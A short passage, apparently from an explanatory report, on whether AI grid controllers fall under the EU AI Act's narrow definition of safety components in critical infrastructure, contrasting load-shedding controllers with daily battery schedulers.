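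The requirement may not apply to some grid controllers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions, including that its developer intends it as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure does not need to function. The Commission's example is a fire alarm control system in a data centre. A controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse has a clear protective role, but one that schedules batteries every day might count as part of normal operation, even if its schedule determines whether the grid has any reserves left when a freeze begins.
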